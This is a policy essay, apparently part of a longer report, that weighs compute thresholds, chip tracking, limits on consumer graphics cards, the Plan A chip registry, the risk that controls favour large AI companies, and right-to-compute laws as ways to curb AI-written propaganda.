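A legal threshold can cover models that developers train domestically as well as abroad. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs of more than 10^26 operations (1 followed by 26 zeros). It also required owners of very large groups of chips to report where the chips were and how much computing power they had. The reporting rules concerned models that might help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or that might evade human control. The order called for guidance on labels and watermarks to deal with fake content. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before anyone could learn much about how well the reporting worked.

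The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Above that level, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law's introductory text lists disinformation and harm to democratic processes among those risks. A voluntary code for developers adds "harmful manipulation", which includes attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations through persuasion or deception. The law therefore addresses the worry about propaganda without rationing hardware, and developers may still train and publish a model above the threshold if they fulfil these duties.

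The threshold also misses some models that propagandists can use. A common way to estimate training computation is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, that took 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about a fourteenth of the EU threshold. Recorded Future thinks CopyCop probably used altered versions of that model. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 13 trillion tokens, which took about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, or a fifth of the threshold. Even so, people liked Gemma 2's answers about as much as GPT-4's.

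A government could lower the threshold to cover such models, but it would then have to supervise many more developers, some with modest budgets. A threshold is easier to enforce for the largest new models, because their developers are well known and spend heavily on chips. This would be useful if some dangerous form of persuasion first appears in very large models, as Goldstein and colleagues feared. In that case, the EU duties would give the developer a reason to look for it before release.

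### Tracking chips after export

Officials rarely know where a chip is after it leaves the country, a problem the Chip Security Act addresses. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that Commerce could require inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips themselves. In the last method, a trusted server would send a message to the chip and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing would take more than 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, which would show that it was not in Singapore.

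Companies disagree about whether the bill's requirements would work in practice. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked about his account. Three companies that make tracking technology, and would profit from the bill, wrote to Congress in favour of it.

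Nvidia has since weakened the association's argument. According to Faisal, the company announced at the end of November that it would require some of its cloud customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. The announcement does not settle the question, because a program that works with cooperative customers is easier to build than one that smugglers cannot defeat.

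The bill might also produce weaker checks than its supporters expect. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives Commerce up to a year after the law takes effect to require a security mechanism, and "periodic" audits would count as one. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that a company could move chips before an expected inspection, and argues that inspectors should arrive at random. That criticism seems right, but it applies to how Commerce might use the law. Officials could still choose random inspections or location signals.

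Congress may soon decide on the Chip Security Act and two other export bills. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By November a proposed amendment to the Senate version included chip-security requirements and a ban on exporting some very powerful chips (Mollenkamp, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, 2026). Tim Scott first endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval supporters needed to include the bills, but neither chamber had yet passed the final text.

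Better tracking could shorten investigations like the one into Megaspeed and make large-scale smuggling riskier. But a location signal shows where a chip is, not who is using it or what for. If a propagandist rented a chip in an approved data centre in Malaysia, the signal would show nothing wrong.

### Gaming cards and other consumer hardware

Consumer hardware is much harder to control because it is legal and common, and people use it to play games, edit films and design buildings as well as to run language models. The shipment figures that Lohn and Musser used imply that Nvidia alone sold about 47 million graphics processors a year to buyers other than data centres. A registry of these cards would have to cover private second-hand sales and cards bought before the registry existed.

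The American export rules have already had trouble separating the two kinds of chip. Under the 2023 formula, Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scores about 5,300, above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, a version for China with about 11 per cent fewer processing cores. The new card has the same 24 GB of memory and the same memory speed, so it would run a propagandist's language model almost as well.

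The closest precedent for restricting what consumer graphics cards can do comes from cryptocurrency. In 2021, people were buying so many cards to mine Ethereum, a digital currency, that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia wanted to keep cards available for gamers and sell separate products to miners, so it released cards that detected Ethereum mining and did it at about half speed. Within weeks, it accidentally published software that removed the limit from the first card, and by May 2022 outside programmers had fully defeated the limit on many later ones. Nvidia dropped the limiter later that year, after Ethereum stopped using mining.

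The limiter probably made some cards less attractive to miners for about a year. A similar delay might be worth having for a dangerous new AI ability. However, Ethereum mining was one calculation that few gamers needed, while language models use the same kind of arithmetic as many other programs, including the neural network that sharpens the picture in games on Nvidia's cards. A limiter would have to distinguish between these uses even as programmers kept changing the software. It would also have to distinguish a propagandist's request from a student's, which even AI providers often cannot do. Like the mining limiter, it would affect only new cards.

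### Plan A and the argument over surveillance

In 2026 a more ambitious proposal, Plan A, started an argument about where such controls would end. It came from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about how AI might lead to disaster. Plan A proposes that the United States and China regulate AI together and track all AI chips, so that neither side has to trust the other. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and admit inspectors. Owners would need permission to resell chips, and eventually either country could stop the chips in the data centres from running.

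Several critics called this an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who helped write *AI 2027*, replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He compared the plan to American rules for controlled medicines such as the sedative Xanax. Factories and pharmacies that handle them must register, admit inspectors and prove their premises are secure. Pharmacies also record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Alexander finds the rules very annoying, and says patients miss prescriptions and sometimes face crippling shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people who do not make or use such drugs hardly notice the system. He thinks chips would be easier to regulate because fewer factories make them.

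Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. He admits that this is rough. His own first estimate was from the 40th to the 75th, while a chip expert's was from the 20th to the 95th. He expects chip prices to rise by perhaps a few per cent, which the general fall in computing costs would soon offset. If he is right, the plan would not noticeably change what propagandists pay, since Musser found that computing is a tiny part of the cost of a post.

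The comparison with medicines is good evidence that a government can register an industry without watching the whole population, but weaker evidence that registration prevents misuse. Between 2006 and 2012, American drug companies reported the distribution of about 76 billion opioid pain pills to a federal database, and many pills still reached people who misused them. Officials often failed to act on these records in time. Unlike a pill, a chip also keeps working for years, and people can make unlimited copies of the model it produces.

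Alexander also overstates how much of this is already law. He says the Trump administration enacted several similar controls in January 2026, including customer checks and outside testing of chips. Those conditions apply to companies seeking a licence to export certain chips to China or Macau. They are a precedent for making chip sellers vouch for their customers, but not for registering every buyer in the United States.

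Critics object more specifically that no clear line separates AI chips from consumer chips, so a registry of AI chips would eventually have to include consumer chips too. Alexander answers that the gap is large. An H100 costs about $40,000, and hundreds of small chips linked together are a poor substitute for one. The largest successful training run across separate sites reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of the leading models, and even that used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret.

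Plan A includes a contingency for consumer hardware. If production seemed likely to roughly double, governments might limit it through tradable permits, or manufacturers might redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. At current growth rates this would not happen until the mid-2030s. Alexander says that people would keep their present devices and would never need a licence to buy a laptop, though they might pay a tax on it for a time. Critics can fairly reply that Plan A itself expects the boundary between restricted and unrestricted hardware to move. Once a permit system exists, a later government could use it for other purposes.

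For a rule about training the largest models, the line between data centres and gaming computers is easy to draw because the two differ so greatly. But the critics are right about running a model that writes propaganda, since an ordinary gaming card is enough. Plan A's contingency would not change this, because a redesigned chip that could not train a model might still run one, and the redesign would not affect devices that people already own. To stop those devices from running language models, a government would have to inspect or control private computers, which is the kind of surveillance that Alexander says Plan A does not need.

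## Whether hardware controls favour large AI companies

The last premise is that the benefits of hardware controls outweigh the harm to trade, competition and freedom. The most common objection is that the controls would protect the leading companies. This objection combines three claims: that these companies proposed controls to gain from them, that they would gain whatever their motives, and that the harm would outweigh any reduction in propaganda. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company can sincerely propose a rule that it profits from, and a rule that helps incumbents may still be worth having.

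### How rules on hardware can help incumbents

Much of the cost of obeying a rule is the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose a licence for large-scale training costs a developer $3 million a year in lawyers, audits and tests. That is 0.1 per cent of a $3 billion annual AI budget, but 30 per cent of a $10 million one. The smaller company might drop the project or sell itself to a bigger one. In medicine, an extreme case, a study cited by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $985 million. That sum includes research as well as regulatory compliance, but few small companies can raise it.

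A general rise in chip prices would do less to change which companies succeed. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) quotes an investors' report that AI companies had spent more than 80 per cent of their capital on computing. If registration raised chip prices by 3 per cent, such a company's costs would rise by about 2.4 per cent, and its larger rivals would pay more too.

Licensing data centres would help the companies that own them. Under Microsoft's 2023 plan, a developer without a licensed data centre would have to rent space in someone else's, probably from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which also build AI models or invest in companies that do. Customer checks would give the cloud company a further advantage, because it would learn who was planning a large training run and broadly why, even if the customer was a competitor. According to Vipra and Myers West, the US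 Federal Trade Commission warned in June 2023 that companies selling both computing and AI might favour themselves and their partners over new entrants. A law could forbid cloud staff to pass customers' details to their AI colleagues, but a regulator would struggle to detect breaches.

Some licence conditions are impossible for an open-weight developer to meet, however much it spends. If a licence requires the developer to watch for misuse and cut off offenders, only a company that keeps the model on its own servers can comply. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that in 2026 the American government banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, then allowed its release once the company promised more safeguards. The developer of a downloadable model could not have made an equivalent promise, because users can remove its safeguards.

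People who could no longer download good new models would have to pay for API access. At $10 per million tokens, 50 million tokens would cost $500, while a gaming computer can generate that many with about $25 of electricity. Users would also lose privacy. After a mass shooting killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the shooter's account months before, and about a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to tell the police. Some people will think OpenAI should have reported the account, and others that it should not read customers' conversations at all, but no company could have seen the conversations if the model had been running on a private computer.

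Hardware controls could both help and hurt Nvidia. With over 90 per cent of the market, it could meet a requirement to build tracking or licensing into every chip more easily than a new chip designer, which would have to spread the cost over far fewer sales. Programmers also depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software for using its chips, and Vipra and Myers West argue that this dependence already protects the company from competitors. Rules written around Nvidia's products could strengthen that protection. Export controls, however, have hurt the company. After officials began requiring a licence for its H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The same controls gave Chinese chip makers a better chance in their home market.

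### Power, competition and enforcement

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching and research group fast.ai, made the broadest case against control in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in July 2023. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Many of its authors had links to OpenAI or Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors.

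Howard argues that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer, so no developer can guarantee that people will use it harmlessly. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must keep the model from the public and allow only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The company's employees could still study the full model, alter it and use it to build the next one, so their lead over everyone else would grow. He also argues that if AI became extremely powerful, these companies could become stronger than any state. Ambitious people would look for jobs in them, or in the government departments that decide who may have a model. He calls the result an "Age of Dislightenment", in which society loses the openness and shared knowledge it gained in the Enlightenment.

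He would regulate what people do with AI instead. Someone who uses a model to cause harm would be liable, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. He also wants powerful models to be open because he thinks most people would use them to create and protect, and that defenders need the same tools as attackers.

Howard's argument is strongest for the very powerful systems that his opponents also fear, since holding such a system privately would be an enormous advantage. It is weaker for propaganda, because the models that write short posts are already public and the researchers who track fake accounts can use them too. He also thought limits on training computation were impossible to enforce, because gamers worldwide could pool their machines. So far he has been wrong, as no training run spread across separate sites has come close to the scale of the largest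 runs.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), but gave more attention to competition. They used Falcon, then one of the best open models, to show how cheap training was becoming. Its developers trained it on 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost between $800,000 and $2.3 million at Amazon's rental prices of $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour. Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost below $1 million because bulk buyers pay less. They argued that as costs fell, more people would be able to train a model of any given ability, and a government would need increasingly harsh surveillance to find them all. In their view, licensing would delay this spread by a few years at most.

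Kapoor and Narayanan also expected licences to make some risks worse. If thousands of apps run on one company's model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, and a job applicant the model rejects once may be rejected for every other job. They also worried that a few companies would decide what people may say through a chatbot, and that the opinions those chatbots expressed could influence an enormous number of users. The persuasion experiments make this influence more plausible than it was in 2023. Users of a popular chatbot come back every day, while a covert operator has to find people willing to talk. A licensing system meant to reduce propaganda could therefore leave a few companies unusually well placed to spread it, though Kapoor and Narayanan did not accuse any company of planning to.

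A licence can be both hard to enforce and bad for competition if only some people obey it. If everyone ignored the rule, it could not keep anyone out of the market. But a start-up in Boston would apply for a licence and bear the cost, while a propaganda agency in Moscow would never apply. This is the worst outcome for fighting propaganda, since honest competitors would suffer and the agency would carry on.

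Guha and colleagues examined whether officials could run a licensing system. A car regulator can design crash tests because cars crash in familiar ways, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer applies for a licence. Developers also update models frequently, so officials would have to decide which changes require a new application. Slow licensing would hurt incumbents as well as newcomers. The US Food and Drug Administration took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard drug application in 2018. Models that run on gaming computers have trailed the leading ones by roughly six to twelve months, so a review that slow could use up most of a leading developer's advantage.

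They also warn about capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. They cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will require licences in health care. Other studies found that licences improved the quality of care in occupations that had not previously required them, so the evidence is more mixed than critics of licensing sometimes suggest. All of this evidence applies to AI only by analogy, because no country had run a licensing system for general-purpose models long enough for anyone to measure its effect on competition.

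The AI Now Institute, which studies corporate power in technology, argued in April 2023 that a few companies already controlled large models because of the computing power and data these models require, and that even open-source projects depended on those companies' machines. Five months later, in the institute's longer study of computing, Vipra and Myers West called the supply of computing power "profoundly monopolized at key points". They proposed separating cloud companies from chip design and AI development, making chip software work across brands, requiring cloud companies to treat all customers equally, and blocking harmful mergers. They approved of the Federal Trade Commission's challenge to Nvidia's planned purchase of the chip designer Arm, which Nvidia abandoned in 2022.

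If AI is already concentrated in a few large companies, rejecting hardware controls would leave it that way, so a particular control should be judged by how much worse it would make the concentration. People who worry about the power of these companies can still support regulation. AI Now, for example, wants stricter scrutiny of large models. Large companies have also used the interests of small developers to argue against rules for themselves. AI Now describes how, in September 2022, ten trade associations led by the Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, argued that making developers of general-purpose AI liable under European law would damage open-source work.

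### What the companies lobbied for

In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to Congress an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Days later, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority for the most powerful systems and suggested that it could track computing power and energy use. They wanted companies and open-source projects below a high threshold to remain free of licences and audits. OpenAI had privately been resisting other rules. A document that Time published in June 2023 showed that the company had told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

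California's bill SB 1047 tested these positions in 2024. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, and required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers. Small developers would have been almost entirely exempt. OpenAI and Meta both opposed the bill, and OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

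By 2025 OpenAI was asking for less regulation at home and more pressure on Chinese competitors. In its March 2025 submission to the White House on a national AI plan, it requested protection from state AI laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. It wanted to keep tiered access to American chips for different countries, with more allies in the top tier. It also described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as state-controlled and proposed that top-tier countries ban Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's AI chips, and Chinese models that created security risks. This hardware restriction would directly hurt OpenAI's rivals. Two months later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

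Microsoft proposed licensed data centres in 2023 but objected when export rules limited its own data centres. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to remove limits on chips for data centres in friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland. Later that year Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chip makers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. Microsoft is one of the largest American buyers. Nvidia opposed the bill, and Congress left it out of the annual defence law.

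Nvidia has opposed most controls on its products. It attacked the Biden administration's January 2025 plan to cap chip sales to most countries, and that May its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls on China a failure. In August its chief security officer argued that putting a remote off switch in every chip would help hackers. That is a serious technical objection, even if Nvidia has a commercial interest in making it.

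Meta campaigned for open-weight models. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in July 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away did not reduce its revenue the way it would reduce a closed developer's. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release.

These positions closely match each company's business. OpenAI, which sells access to models, proposed licences for the strongest models. Microsoft, which rents out data centres, wanted developers to use licensed data centres. Nvidia, which sells chips, resisted limits on chip sales. The pattern suggests that self-interest shaped the proposals, but it can't show that anyone invented a safety concern as a pretext, because people easily come to believe what benefits them. OpenAI's later conduct also fits poorly with a long-term plan to shut out competitors through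 licensing. It opposed a bill that would have exempted most of its competitors, turned against government approval and released open-weight models of its own.

Some of the strongest supporters of controls had no AI products to protect. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the Future of Life Institute and the youth campaign group Encode Justice backed federal licences with requirements that varied by level of risk. The researchers and campaigners behind the earliest hardware proposals of 2023 also had little to gain from higher profits at OpenAI. It is therefore plausible that large AI companies made particular proposals for their own gain, but unproven that this explains the whole movement.

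Chatbot subscribers made a related accusation in a lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

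The suit's claims are unproven, and the subscribers will need more evidence than similar public statements, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that parallel behaviour alone does not establish a conspiracy. American law also generally protects companies that lobby together for a new law, even one that would hurt their competitors. Asking Congress for hardware controls would therefore normally be legal, but a private agreement to release models more slowly might not be. Such an agreement could benefit every company in it, because each could spend less on development without falling behind the others.

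### Exemptions, public computing and Plan A

The simplest way to protect small developers is to exempt them. Falcon's developers trained its 40 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took 2.4 × 10^23 operations. That is about a fortieth of the European threshold and a four-hundredth of the one in President Biden's order. Kapoor and Narayanan used Falcon to show the weakness of licensing, but it would not have needed a licence under either limit. Reaching the European threshold takes about half the computation estimated for GPT-4, or some $25 million at 2023 prices. A developer with that much money is not tiny, but a $3 million compliance bill would still hurt it far more than it would hurt Google.

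Legislators could also put the burden on the largest companies alone. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed in 2023 that only dominant platforms, defined by their number of users and sales, should need a licence. The usual worry is that regulation favours incumbents, and this approach would do the opposite. But Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before ChatGPT. A rule based on size would have missed it until after the release.

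Governments can also supply computing power. France paid for the Jean Zay supercomputer, on which an international group of researchers trained the open language model BLOOM. In 2023, Britain announced £900 million for a supercomputer. In the United States, the planners of a National AI Research Resource recommended at least 18 suppliers so that no company could dominate it. Vipra and Myers West doubted this would work, because chips were so scarce that the project would probably have to contract with a large cloud company. When a pilot opened in January 2024, Nvidia contributed $30 million in technology and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. Public computing can help universities and start-ups train models, but they still depend on the main suppliers.

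Plan A offers the most unusual reply. After 2030 it would stop large companies in the United States and China from training new open-weight models. It would also require every company that trains a model to publish the research behind it, so that any other company with as much computing power could build something comparable. This would remove one of the main advantages Howard worried about, secret knowledge of how to build the next model. All the companies would face the same ceiling on computation. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

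Alexander supports the plan but calls the ban on open weights "a genuine cost to freedom". He suggests the loss may be small, because companies may not want to give away models that cost $10 billion to train. On Astral Codex Ten he also gives the best reason to distrust the bargain. A government could pass the ban, which concentrates power, without the duty to publish, which spreads it. It could also order foreign providers to block its citizens, and most would obey. Even if politicians passed both parts, published research would be of little use to someone who wants to run a good model privately at home. They could choose between providers, but every provider could see their requests.

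None of these replies settles whether the harm to competition exceeds the benefit against propaganda, because both depend on how strict the control is.

| Control | Who bears the cost, apart from propagandists | Likely effect on propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for very large training runs | A few well-funded developers | Little, unless the duties delay or change models that can hold long persuasive conversations |
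| Licences that keep the best new models in approved data centres | Open-weight developers, and users who want to run those models privately | A longer delay for such models, with little effect on short posts |
| Plan A's ban on new open-weight models | The same groups, from 2030 | Propagandists keep every model released before the ban |
| Limits on gaming cards and laptops | Almost everyone who buys a computer | Small operators would struggle once their present machines wore out; states would find other hardware |

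Stricter controls would hinder propagandists more but would also do more harm to everybody else, because both use the same models and machines. A high threshold exempts small models, which spares small companies but also misses CopyCop, whose model was probably far too small to reach it. A control strict enough to affect operators of that kind would also affect students, small businesses and newspapers. If propaganda is the only concern, the critics are right about the strict controls in the lower half of the table. Their case is much weaker against light duties on the largest developers, which would probably do little harm to competition. The main objection to those duties is that they would barely affect propagandists.

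### Private computing and lawful speech

Some American states have tried to protect computing from government restrictions. Montana was the first to pass such a law, which the governor signed on 17 April 2025, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases the right to compute on the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression. The act covers hardware, software, algorithms and almost anything else used to process information. Government restrictions on the private ownership or lawful use of these things that infringe those constitutional rights must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

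Two of the compelling interests the law lists bear directly on misinformation: dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public, and protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content. The state can therefore still act against a network of fake accounts, including one that posts only true stories under invented names.

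A limit on hardware would be harder to defend in court. If Montana capped the memory of gaming cards to stop people from running language models that write propaganda, a court would probably strike down the cap. The state could cite its interest in preventing deception, but the cap would affect every gamer and film editor to reach a few propagandists. The law also defines a compelling interest as one that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means, and prosecuting the people behind a deceptive campaign would be less restrictive.

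Montana's act is weaker than its name suggests because it binds only state and local government. Export controls, a federal training threshold or a national registry of chips could still apply there. Other states have moved slowly. New Hampshire's version added a right to privacy to the justification (New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026)), but legislators sent it for further study and it did not become law (Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026)). An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025).

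Supporters like right-to-compute laws because they make the government justify a restriction before it takes effect. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state politicians, says this moves the burden of proof from the citizen to the government. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which praises the Montana law, describes it as a guarantee for organisations as well as individuals, so the burden moves for companies too. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* reports critics' fear that large corporations will benefit most, because states and towns would find it harder to regulate AI projects. Montana's act does list nuisances from data centres among the interests that can justify a restriction. But the owner of a thousand-acre data centre can invoke the same right as someone with a laptop,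 so a law against hardware controls can favour incumbents, as can the controls themselves.

A more serious worry is that a government able to ration computing could use that power to restrict lawful speech. Governments have done something similar with paper. In 1972 India limited newspapers to ten pages as part of its rationing of imported newsprint, and its Supreme Court struck down the limit as a violation of free expression. The US state of Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publishers used but exempted the first $100,000 of purchases each year, so only 11 publishers had to pay in 1974. The US Supreme Court overturned the tax in 1983 because it singled out the press and because the exemption concentrated it on a few large newspapers.

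The comparison between newsprint and AI chips is imperfect because people also use the chips to design drugs, forecast weather and steer cars. A general rule about chips therefore does not single out speakers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may partly protect models or their outputs without ruling out regulation. It adds that a licensing system would have to satisfy administrative law and define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in a model.

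A chip rule could be easier to challenge in court if the government's official reasons for it include misinformation. Restricting chips to keep them from a foreign army has little to do with what Americans say. But restricting them because people might use them to write misleading posts limits a tool because of the speech it produces, and American courts are usually much less tolerant of that. Most political falsehoods are legal in the United States, and an influence operation may not contain any false statements.
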